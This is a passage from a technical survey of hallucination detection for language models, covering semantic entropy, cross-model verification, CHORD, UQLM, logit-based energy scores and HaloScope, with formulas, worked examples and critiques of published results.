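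EigenScore, from the paper *INSIDE* (2024), compares hidden states and so needs access to the model's internals. It represents each sampled answer by one vector, subtracts from each vector the mean of its own coordinates, and collects the products of all pairs of vectors in an $N \times N$ matrix $\Sigma$. The score is

$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{N}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\lambda_i$$

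where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$ and $\alpha$ is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Take two answers whose vectors have length 1 after centring, with $\alpha = 0.001$. If the vectors are identical, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and the score is −3.1. If they are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0. Higher scores therefore mean more varied answers.

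### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1 and record the probability of each.

They then cluster the answers using a model that judges whether one text entails, or implies, another. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other. The entailment model also gets the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" The algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of every existing cluster and opens a new cluster if none matches. Comparing with one member is enough if, whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. The entailment model's judgments may not meet this condition, in which case the clusters can depend on the order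 of the samples.

The probability of a cluster $C_k$ is the total probability of its answers, divided by the total for all the samples:

$$P(C_k) = \frac{\sum_{a \in C_k} \tilde{p}(a)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{a \in C_j}\tilde{p}(a)}, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_{k} P(C_k)\log P(C_k)$$

Here $\tilde{p}(a)$ is the length-normalised probability of answer $a$, which is the exponential of its mean token log-probability. Farquhar and colleagues admit that length normalisation has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in practice. The discrete version gives every sample the same weight, so $P(C_k)$ is the share of samples in cluster $C_k$.

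Suppose ten equally weighted answers split into five that mean Paris, three that mean Tokyo and two that mean London. The cluster probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and

$$\text{SE} = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum. Ten answers that all mean Paris give 0, however differently they put it, and so do ten answers that all mean Tokyo.

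Clustering can also wrongly separate compatible answers. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" to a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so clustering put the two in different clusters and a correct answer looked like a confabulation.

As Bouchard and Chauhan note, the score also applies to the question rather than to any particular answer. In the example above, it is 1.03 whether the user received "Paris" or "London". *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tries to score single claims by sorting 25 samples into those that entail the claim, contradict it or are neutral towards it, then taking the entropy of the three shares. However, if all 25 samples contradict the claim, the entropy is 0 and the claim looks safe. Averaging the probability of contradiction, as some of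 the SelfCheckGPT-style scores do, avoids this problem.

### How well it works

Farquhar and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature*, tested semantic entropy on six open models: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. Each model wrote one-sentence answers to 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, Wikipedia facts, life sciences, Google searches and simple arithmetic problems. The test was closed-book because the models made too few errors when given the source passages.

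Over the 30 pairings of model and dataset, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790. Naive entropy, which uses the same samples but ignores their meaning, scored 0.691, so clustering adds about 0.10. P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true, scored 0.698 even with labelled examples in the prompt. A classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.687 and did worse on datasets it had not been trained on. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full one.

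In a test on longer text, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, which were split into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. This method beat both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, although 150 claims is a small sample.

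Later comparisons are less favourable. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, tested several training-free detectors on eight newer open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using seven benchmarks that cover code and tool use as well as question answering. The table gives averages over all of them.

| Detector | Answers sampled | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | One | 0.65 |
| Lexical similarity | Several | 0.67 |
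| EigenScore | Several | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.70 |

Semantic entropy still leads this group, but by only 0.05 over perplexity and 0.01 over EigenScore. InterrogateLLM, another training-free method, did slightly better at 0.72. Gabriel and Wang found that, on short factual answers, first-token confidence from a single generation matched semantic agreement.

A better formula for comparing the samples probably won't improve detection much. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, note that semantic entropy and several related scores are all computed from the same table of entailment values between pairs of samples. To estimate how well any score based on that table could perform, they trained a neural network on it using labelled answers. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, with Llama-2-13b-chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the best existing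 score nearly matched the network in every setting. The network's performance is only an estimate of the limit, and a better entailment model might raise it, but the result suggests that the samples contain little further information about truth.

### Self-consistent errors

Ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of 0. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take the model's temperature-0 answer and draw 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer is self-consistent if all 16 have the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

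They counted both kinds of error on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, using nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but comparing sampled answers misses a larger share of them.

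Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, mixed with an equal number of correct answers. The ranges below cover both datasets and four models (Llama3.1-8b, Qwen2.5-7b, Qwen2.5-14b and Mistral-12b).

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
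| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if 15 samples agree with it, so ten fresh samples will nearly always agree too and give a score near 0. Correct answers cannot score much lower than that, so the AUROC is about 0.5 or below. Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that their method does not cover answers that are consistently wrong.

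The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those detectors to fail. Token probabilities lose most of their usefulness on these errors, and even a probe trained on truth labels does worse. The probes also beat semantic entropy on inconsistent errors in six of eight comparisons. This weakens an argument by Farquhar and colleagues. They inferred that confabulations are a main source of error partly because semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could in principle detect any kind of error. But their classifier, a logistic regression on final hidden states with 400 training questions per dataset, may have been weak.

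Tan and colleagues suggested that common misconceptions in the training data were one possible cause but did not test this. Semantic Energy, a variant of semantic entropy, replaces the probabilities with raw logits, partly to distinguish between answers when all the samples agree.

### Asking a second model

If a model repeats its mistake every time, a different model might not. Xue and colleagues sample ten answers from the model under test and ten from a second model, the verifier. They measure disagreement within the first set as 1 minus the average entailment between its members, and disagreement between the sets in the same way, then take a weighted average:

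$$(1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{cross}}$$

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, $D_{\text{self}}$ is 0. If the verifier's answers all differ from that answer, $D_{\text{cross}}$ is 1, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the score rises to 0.5. Adding Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the verifier raised AUROC by up to about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Weaker verifiers also helped, even when Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the model being tested.

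To save computation, Xue and colleagues also propose calling the verifier only when self-consistency is in a middle range. This keeps 95% of the gain while calling the verifier for 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset. But the verifier then doesn't check the most consistent answers, which include self-consistent errors, so the shortcut is unsuitable when the verifier is meant mainly to catch those errors.

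The cross-model probe of Tan and colleagues takes less compute because the second model, the verifier, processes the first model's answer once and generates no text. A second probe then scores the verifier's hidden states. Adding this score to the original probe's raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, or from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes had been trained on the other dataset. Much of the benefit seems to depend on a more capable verifier. For answers by Qwen2.5-7b on SciQ, 3-billion-parameter verifiers raised AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while Llama3.1-70b raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72b as the verifier, the best weighting gave the original probe's score zero weight.

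A second model can't help when it makes the same mistake as the first, and the evidence on how often that happens looks contradictory. Tan and colleagues report that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

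The 9.6% is a share of all the questions where the first model failed, including the many that the larger model presumably got right, whereas the 87% covers only models that were wrong. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, so some agreement is due to chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used questions with three wrong options, where two models guessing at random would agree on a third of their shared errors, but two related Llama models agreed on 97%. Agreement was also higher between models from the same developer and between models that were both accurate. A verifier from a different family is therefore the better choice, but improving both models may make their remaining errors more alike.

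Polling more models does not remove the problem. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors explain part of the vote's shortfall, and some of the rest is probably due to weaker models outvoting the best one.

### CHORD: learning from other models' errors

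Deng and colleagues' method, CHORD, uses other models only for training. It trains a detector on labelled answers and hidden states from several models, then applies it to a model absent from the training data. Because each model arranges its hidden states differently, CHORD cuts the hidden states from selected layers and tokens into blocks, treats each block as a node in a graph, and learns from the relations between nodes. During training, it repeatedly holds out one of the source models and favours changes to the detector that also improve detection on that model.

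In the main test, Deng and colleagues held out one model family at a time, for example training on Qwen and Ministral models and testing on Llama. CHORD had a mean AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.715 for InterrogateLLM, and ranked first in all 56 pairings of model and benchmark. Four ordinary trained detectors averaged between 0.498 and 0.518, which is close to chance. CHORD's lead was smallest on program code, at 0.734 to 0.694.

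CHORD had one advantage in this comparison, because its training data included labelled answers from the same seven benchmarks, while the training-free methods used none. When Deng and colleagues held out a benchmark but kept the model the same, CHORD scored 0.780. They did not test a new model and a new benchmark together, as many users would need to. The method also needs the hidden states of the model under test, so it can't be used with most commercial models. The main results don't separate self-consistent errors from the rest, so they don't show whether CHORD overcomes that weakness.

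### UQLM: a tuned ensemble

Bouchard and Chauhan combine several kinds of score in a Python toolkit called UQLM. Each score $\hat{s}_k$ runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more confidence, and the ensemble is a weighted average:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k} w_k \hat{s}_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The components include the share of samples that exactly match the original answer, the average probability that a sample does not contradict it, and discrete semantic entropy rescaled as $1 - \text{SE}/\log(m+1)$ for $m$ extra samples. Token-probability scores can be added where the interface supplies them. A judge model, which may be the one that wrote the answer, replies "correct", "incorrect" or "I am not sure", scored as 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. Tuning the weights requires a set of graded answers.

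The toolkit's tests used 15 extra samples per question and 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The table gives F1 for answers by gemini-1.0-pro. F1 here measures how well a score identifies correct answers, not hallucinated ones.

| Dataset | Best sampling score | Best token-probability score | Best judge | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
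| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The high F1 values partly reflect how often the model was right. Gemini answered about 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so accepting every answer would already give an F1 of 0.82. The ensemble beats the best sampling score only on GSM8K. Its main advantage is that it performs reasonably on every dataset, whereas the best single score changes from one dataset to the next. But a user with graded answers could also use them to pick the best single score, which on these figures would usually perform almost as well.

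The judges did badly. The better one reached an AUROC of only 0.51 on SVAMP, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy. Both models in the study, gemini-1.0-pro and gpt-3.5-16k-turbo, are now old, and Bouchard and Chauhan expect that newer judges might do better. Better judges would matter for self-consistent errors, because a repeated wrong answer gets the highest agreement score and often a high token probability. Only a judge from another model adds outside information, and tuning will give it little weight if it is usually unreliable.

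### The cost of sampling, and semantic entropy probes

Semantic entropy needs ten extra generations for each answer. It also needs 18 entailment judgements if all ten answers agree in meaning, and up to 90, two for each of the 45 pairs, if they all differ. Fewer samples may be enough, since Xue and colleagues cite earlier results in which the benefit levelled off after three to five. A verifier adds ten more generations. If it has 70 billion parameters and the model under test has 7 billion, it adds about ten times the original computation.

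Some methods that generate only one answer perform about as well as those that sample several. Chatterjee and colleagues propose one called HIDE, which measures the statistical dependence between the hidden states of the prompt and those of the answer. Across six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, HIDE achieved an AUROC about 3% higher in relative terms than the best multi-sample method and took 51% less time. The multi-sample baselines they describe are length-normalised entropy, lexical similarity and EigenScore, so it is unclear how HIDE compares with semantic entropy.

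*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear probe to predict directly from a single hidden state whether semantic entropy will be high. The training targets come from sampling and clustering answers to a set of questions. These targets measure disagreement between samples, so training requires no truth labels. Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples for a new question. In tests with Llama-2-7B, these probes generalized to new tasks better than probes trained directly on correctness, but they performed worse than sampling methods that use ten times as much compute.

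The probes must be trained separately for each model. In the test by Deng and colleagues, semantic entropy probes trained on other model families had a mean AUROC of about 0.52. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give a score of 0 to a self-consistent error, where the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

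## Energy scores from raw logits

Comparing samples fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer, and token probabilities are also much less useful for detecting those errors. Some researchers therefore use the logits, whose overall size softmax discards when it converts them to probabilities. If that size tends to be larger for subjects that a model learned well, it could help separate well-founded answers from baseless ones, even when the model would repeat either every time. Researchers call such scores energies, after the idea in physics that low-energy states are stable, and they treat low energy as a sign of confidence.

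### Recognising unfamiliar images

The basic score comes from image classification. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of the ten to any picture, often with a probability near 1, even if the picture shows something else. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, wanted a score that recognises such unfamiliar inputs. For an input $x$ with logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, they use

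$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, set to 1 in what follows. The Olympics logits of 4, 2 and 1 from earlier give an energy of −4.17. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is usually close to minus that logit.

In one example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a top probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Liu and colleagues then tested the classifier on six collections of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones using the top probability and 33% using energy. The average AUROC was only slightly higher with energy, at 0.919 compared with 0.909, and the top probability had the higher AUROC on two collections,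 one of them the house numbers.

A popular misconception may be entirely familiar to the model, so a familiar input can still lead to a false answer. The energy formula also leaves out the answer itself. Chatterjee and colleagues write it for language models as a function of the logits that follow the prompt, so "Paris" and "Tokyo" would get the same score as answers to the same question. They used it as a baseline for HIDE, their method based on hidden states. HIDE's AUROC was about 29% higher in relative terms than the best single-answer baseline's, and the baselines included both energy and perplexity. The plain energy score therefore doesn't look like a strong hallucination detector.

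### Two energies in every token probability

To score an answer, one needs the energy of the chosen token as well. Let $z_t(v)$ be the logit of token $v$ at step $t$, after the model has read the prompt and the earlier tokens. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, define a logit energy for the chosen token $x_t$ and a marginal energy for the whole vocabulary:

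$$E^{\ell}_t = -z_t(x_t), \qquad E^{m}_t = -\log \sum_{v} e^{z_t(v)}$$

The marginal energy is the 2020 energy score applied to one step of text generation. Taking the negative logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = E^{\ell}_t - E^{m}_t$$

so a token's negative log-probability is the difference between the two energies. For "Paris", with a logit of 4, this is −4 − (−4.17) = 0.17, the same value as before. If all three logits rise by 10, the energies become −14 and −14.17, and the difference is still 0.17.

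That subtraction removes the overall size of the logits, so someone with only the token probabilities cannot recover it. Marginal energy can't be a pure measure of how spread out the probability is, although conference slides by Minut and colleagues describe it as showing this spread. Three equal logits of 1 and three equal logits of 10 both give probabilities of one third each, but their marginal energies are −2.1 and −11.1.

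### Semantic Energy

Semantic Energy, which Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, propose as a repair for semantic entropy, keeps the sampling and the grouping by meaning but replaces the probabilities with logits. For each of the $n$ sampled answers, the method averages the logit energies of the tokens. It then adds up these averages over the cluster $C_k$ and divides by the total number of samples:

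$$U(C_k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in C_k} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z_t\big(x_t^{(i)}\big)$$

where $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$. Every answer in a cluster gets the cluster's score, and a lower score means more confidence. Suppose three of five samples mean Paris, with a mean logit of 22, and two mean Tokyo, with a mean logit of 20. Paris scores −(3 × 22)/5 = −13.2 and Tokyo scores −(2 × 20)/5 = −8. Unlike semantic entropy, which gives one value for the question, this method can tell the user which of the two answers to prefer.

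When all the samples agree, Semantic Energy still varies from question to question. Ma and colleagues argue that entropy reflects only the randomness of generation, while the size of the logits also reflects how much the model learned about a subject. They tested this on Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, a Baidu model with 21 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese.

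| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, AUROC | Semantic Energy where all samples agree | Wrong answers where all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 | 14% |

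Over all questions, Semantic Energy's AUROC is 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's. Where the samples all agree, semantic entropy gives every question the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, while Semantic Energy averages 0.63. The last column shows how much this blind spot matters. It is calculated from the precision-recall figures that Ma and colleagues report, since a constant score has an average precision equal to the share of right answers. When Qwen3-8B's samples all agreed on a question from Chinese SimpleQA, the answer was wrong nearly half the time.

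An AUROC of 0.63 is still weak. Even over all questions, a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers would also accept 64% to 75% of the wrong ones with Semantic Energy, and 70% to 79% with semantic entropy.

The bigger problem is that semantic entropy was the only outside baseline. On questions where semantic entropy gives every answer the same score, any quantity with some relation to correctness will beat it. The ordinary mean log-probability also varies between such questions, so it would have been a more informative baseline. A test of what raw logits add would keep the same samples, clusters and formula but replace the logits with log-probabilities. Ma and colleagues compared their method with a version that scores single answers without clustering, and clustering clearly helped, but that supports grouping by meaning, which semantic entropy already does.

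### Spilled Energy

Minut and colleagues, at Sapienza University of Rome, need only one answer. Their main score, spilled energy, compares the logit energy of the chosen token with the marginal energy at the next step:

$$\Delta E_t = E^{\ell}_t - E^{m}_{t+1}$$

The formula differs from the negative log-probability only in the time step of its second term. Substituting $E^{\ell}_t = s_t + E^{m}_t$ makes the relation explicit:

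$$\Delta E_t = s_t + \big(E^{m}_t - E^{m}_{t+1}\big)$$

Spilled energy is thus the negative log-probability plus the decrease in marginal energy from one step to the next. Suppose the model has chosen "Paris", which has a logit of 4, and the logits at the next step are 3, 1 and 0. The marginal energy at that next step is −3.17, so the spilled energy is −4 − (−3.17) = −0.83.

Anyone reimplementing the score has to choose its sign, because the paper's definition is inconsistent. It gives the expression above and then expands it into logits as $z_t(x_t) - \log\sum_v e^{z_{t+1}(v)}$, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign and would be +0.83 in the example. According to the text, wrong answers get higher values, which fits the first version if improbable tokens are more often wrong. The sign also matters when combining token scores, because the minimum under one sign is the maximum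 under the other.

Spilled energy is often high on punctuation and on the first words of sentences, where many continuations are reasonable. Minut and colleagues therefore score only the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Rome" in "The capital of Italy is Rome". If a task has a fixed set of labels, they find the label by matching text. For open questions, they give Mistral-7B-Instruct the question and the full answer and ask it to copy out the short answer. They check that the copied words occur in the full answer, retry up to five times if they don't, and drop the answer from the analysis if every attempt fails. When the short answer has several tokens, they take the minimum of the token scores, which performed best overall.

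The method needs no training, but finding the answer tokens takes another model call and doesn't always succeed. For answers by Mistral-Instruct, extraction worked in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. A working system would need some rule for the remaining cases, which may be unusually hard, since extraction can fail because the text never answers the question. The result also depends on this localisation step. Minut and colleagues report that localisation improves spilled energy's average AUROC by about 24%, to 0.733. It is unclear whether they mean percentage points or a relative gain, so the score without localisation is either about 0.49, which is no better than chance, or about 0.59.

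### Results on sums and on nine datasets

Minut and colleagues first tested spilled energy on sums of 13-digit numbers. They made wrong answers by adding a random offset to the right one, from 1 to 10 in the hardest condition and from 1,000 to 10,000 in the easiest. Spilled energy separated right answers from wrong ones well with Llama-3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and it did better than both marginal energy and the chosen token's logit. But the models were teacher-forced on these wrong answers and did not generate them. A model that can do the sum will assign a low probability to a planted digit, so the result is little evidence that spilled energy detects errors the model makes itself.

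The main test used answers to prompts from nine datasets. Three ask for facts: TriviaQA, a set of questions about films, and HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of information. A fourth, HotpotQA-WC, adds source passages to the HotpotQA prompts. The other five cover mathematics, the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and what a pronoun or a gap in a sentence refers to (Winobias and Winogrande). "Hallucination" here means any wrong answer, including labelling a negative review as positive.

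The table gives AUROC for Llama-3-Instruct. It compares spilled energy with probes trained on labelled hidden states, which come from earlier work by Orgad and colleagues. The third column shows the probe trained on the dataset being tested, and the last column shows the average for the eight probes trained on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Spilled energy, minimum | Probe, same dataset | Probes, other datasets |
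|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA-WC | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Movies | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| MNLI | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Math | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Winobias | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Winogrande | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| IMDB | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Spilled energy does well on factual questions and badly on the pronoun and sentiment tasks, so its average of 0.73 is not representative of either group. A user with labelled answers of the right kind would do better on average with a probe. Without them, spilled energy is the better choice for factual questions, where its results are surprisingly strong. It reached 0.87 on TriviaQA with Llama-3-Instruct and 0.92 with Mistral-Instruct, while Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence averaged 0.76 on that dataset with models of similar size. However,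 the spilled energy experiment discarded answers that a second model had failed to extract, and Gabriel and Wang's did not. A comparison on the same answers would be worth running.

The comparison with simpler energy scores is less convincing. These are averages over the nine datasets:

| Score | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3 | Mistral-Instruct | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
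| Chosen token's logit, maximum | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Marginal energy, maximum | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Marginal energy, minimum | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Spilled energy, minimum | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Marginal energy beats spilled energy on the base (not instruction-tuned) version of Mistral and on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma (0.73 to 0.69), while spilled energy wins on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma (0.76 to 0.73). On base Llama-3, the chosen token's logit with minimum pooling averages 0.726, ahead of spilled energy at 0.687. This result is in the paper's appendix but not its main table. Spilled energy's large lead over the logit baseline on that model therefore comes from using maximum pooling for the baseline. Counting the appendix, spilled energy has the best average on three of the six models.

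Even the direction of the simpler scores is unstable. On MNLI, marginal energy with maximum pooling has an AUROC of 0.90 for Llama-3-Instruct and 0.11 for base Llama-3. A user without labels would not know to reverse the score for the base model. On IMDB, the AUROCs for minimum and maximum pooling add up to 1 wherever the paper reports both. An IMDB answer is probably a single token, so its minimum and maximum are the same number, and the direction of scoring seems to flip with the pooling rule. Anyone who picks the better of two such rows after seeing the results is therefore also picking the sign of the score. Spilled energy with minimum pooling is steadier, and its AUROC never falls below 0.43 for the six models.

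Minut and colleagues also argue that instruction tuning improves spilled energy but makes logits overconfident. Spilled energy does improve for both Llama-3 and Mistral, but the logit baseline falls only for Llama-3, by 0.02, and rises by 0.14 for Mistral.

None of the nine-dataset comparisons includes the token's negative log-probability, $s_t$, although it is one of the two parts of spilled energy. This omission is important because if $s_t$ did equally well on the same answer tokens with the same pooling, the change in marginal energy would add nothing, and the method's success would come from finding the right tokens.

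### Shifting the logits

Adding the same constant to every logit at a given step tests the theory behind these scores. The model still produces each text with the same probability, so it makes the same mistakes equally often. A score that changes when the constant is added therefore depends on something that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

If five samples agree in meaning and their chosen tokens have a mean logit of 22, their Semantic Energy is −22. Lowering every logit by 6 raises it to −16, although the answers are unchanged and semantic entropy is still 0. A user who accepts answers with a Semantic Energy below −20 would accept the answer before the change and reject it afterwards.

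Setting a new threshold doesn't always fix this. Suppose all five samples agree on one question, with a mean logit of 12, and three of five agree on another, with a mean logit of 21. The scores are −12 and −12.6, so the divided answer looks slightly safer. Adding 10 to every logit changes the scores to −22 and −18.6, which makes the unanimous answer look safer. This change in the order of the questions could change the AUROC.

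| Score | Add $c$ to all logits at one step | Add $c$ to all logits at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability, token entropy | No change | No change |
| Marginal energy | Falls by $c$ at that step | Falls by $c$ |
| Semantic Energy | Falls if the step belongs to a sample in the cluster | Falls by $c$ times the cluster's share of samples |
| Spilled energy | Falls by $c$ for that token, rises by $c$ for the token before | No change |

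To avoid this problem, Ma and colleagues assume that the normalising sum would be the same at every step if it covered every token that could follow in the real world, not just those in the model's vocabulary. Logits from different steps and questions would then be comparable, but nobody can compute this sum to check the assumption. They concede in their conclusion that logits are not strictly energies, because the training loss is unaffected by the "scale" of the logits. In fact, the loss is unaffected by adding the same constant to every logit, but multiplying the logits does change it. For example, doubling the Olympics logits to 8, 4 and 2 raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.84 to 0.98.

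Adding the same constant to the logits at every step doesn't change the spilled energy, because its two terms shift by the same amount. A shift at a single step does change it: in the "Paris" example, adding 2 to the logits at the next step moves the spilled energy from −0.83 to +1.17.

This matters because Minut and colleagues claim that spilled energy ought to be zero in a correct language model. Their argument starts from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a token given the earlier text is a fraction:

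$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_1, \dots, x_t)}{p(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}$$

Softmax is also a fraction, with the exponentiated logit of the chosen token as its numerator and the sum of exponentiated logits over the vocabulary as its denominator. The paper matches the numerators and denominators of the two fractions. The numerator of the softmax at step $t$ and the denominator at step $t+1$ then both represent the text up to $x_t$, so their energies should be equal.

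But equal fractions can have different numerators and denominators, as 1/2 and 3/6 do, and the chain rule fixes only the ratio. An appendix gives a proof that the normalising constants cancel, but the proof starts by assuming that exponentiated logits are proportional to the probability of the whole text, which is the point in dispute.

One can remove the spill from any model without changing its probabilities. Working forward from the first token, one adds to all the logits at each step whatever constant makes the marginal energy equal to the logit energy of the token just chosen. Spilled energy is then zero at every token of every answer, true or false. Minut and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the architecture or the loss makes the two terms equal, but they are wrong to maintain that the language-modelling objective requires it. The chain rule holds exactly whether or not the spill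 is zero, so a non-zero value does not by itself show that the model has contradicted itself.

The scores may still work, because real models do not shift their logits arbitrarily. For a single example, the gradient of the training loss pushes the right token's logit up by as much as it pushes all the others down in total. Training therefore widens the gaps between logits without directly setting their level. If initialisation and regularisation keep the average logit roughly steady, as Ma and colleagues suggest they might, material the model has learned well would end up with higher top logits and lower energies. This pattern would depend on how people happen to train these models, so it could differ between model families or between a base model and its tuned version. The reversals on MNLI are possible evidence of such differences.

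The case for energy scores is therefore empirical. A useful experiment would be to subtract the average logit at each step before computing the scores. This would show how much of their detection power comes from the gaps between logits and how much comes from the logits' overall level.

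## HaloScope: learning from unlabelled answers

Energy scores reduce a hidden state to one or two numbers per token. A trained classifier can use the whole vector, but somebody first has to label a set of answers as true or false, and those labels may be of little use for the next model. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) is designed to avoid this labelling. It uses the large stock of unlabelled answers that anyone running a chatbot already has, some true and some hallucinated. It estimates which answers are hallucinated from the positions of their hidden states, then trains a classifier on those estimates. An answer counts as hallucinated here if it does not match a reference answer, whether or not the question came with a passage.

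### From hidden states to pseudo-labels

HaloScope uses $N$ questions with one answer each from the same model. Du and colleagues treat the answers as a mixture in which an unknown share $\pi$ are hallucinated and the rest are true.

The model reads each question together with its answer, and the user records the hidden state of the last token at one chosen layer. By that point the model has read the whole exchange, so the vector can reflect all of it. The user then subtracts the average of the $N$ vectors from each of them:

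$$\mathbf{f}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{f}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{f}_i$$

The centred vectors become the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{F}$, and a singular value decomposition splits this matrix into three factors:

$$\mathbf{F} = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^{\top}$$

HaloScope needs only the columns of $\mathbf{V}$ and the diagonal of $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$. Each column $\mathbf{v}_j$ is a direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The first is the direction along which the answers spread out most:

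$$\mathbf{v}_1 = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{v}\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \langle \mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{v}\rangle^2$$

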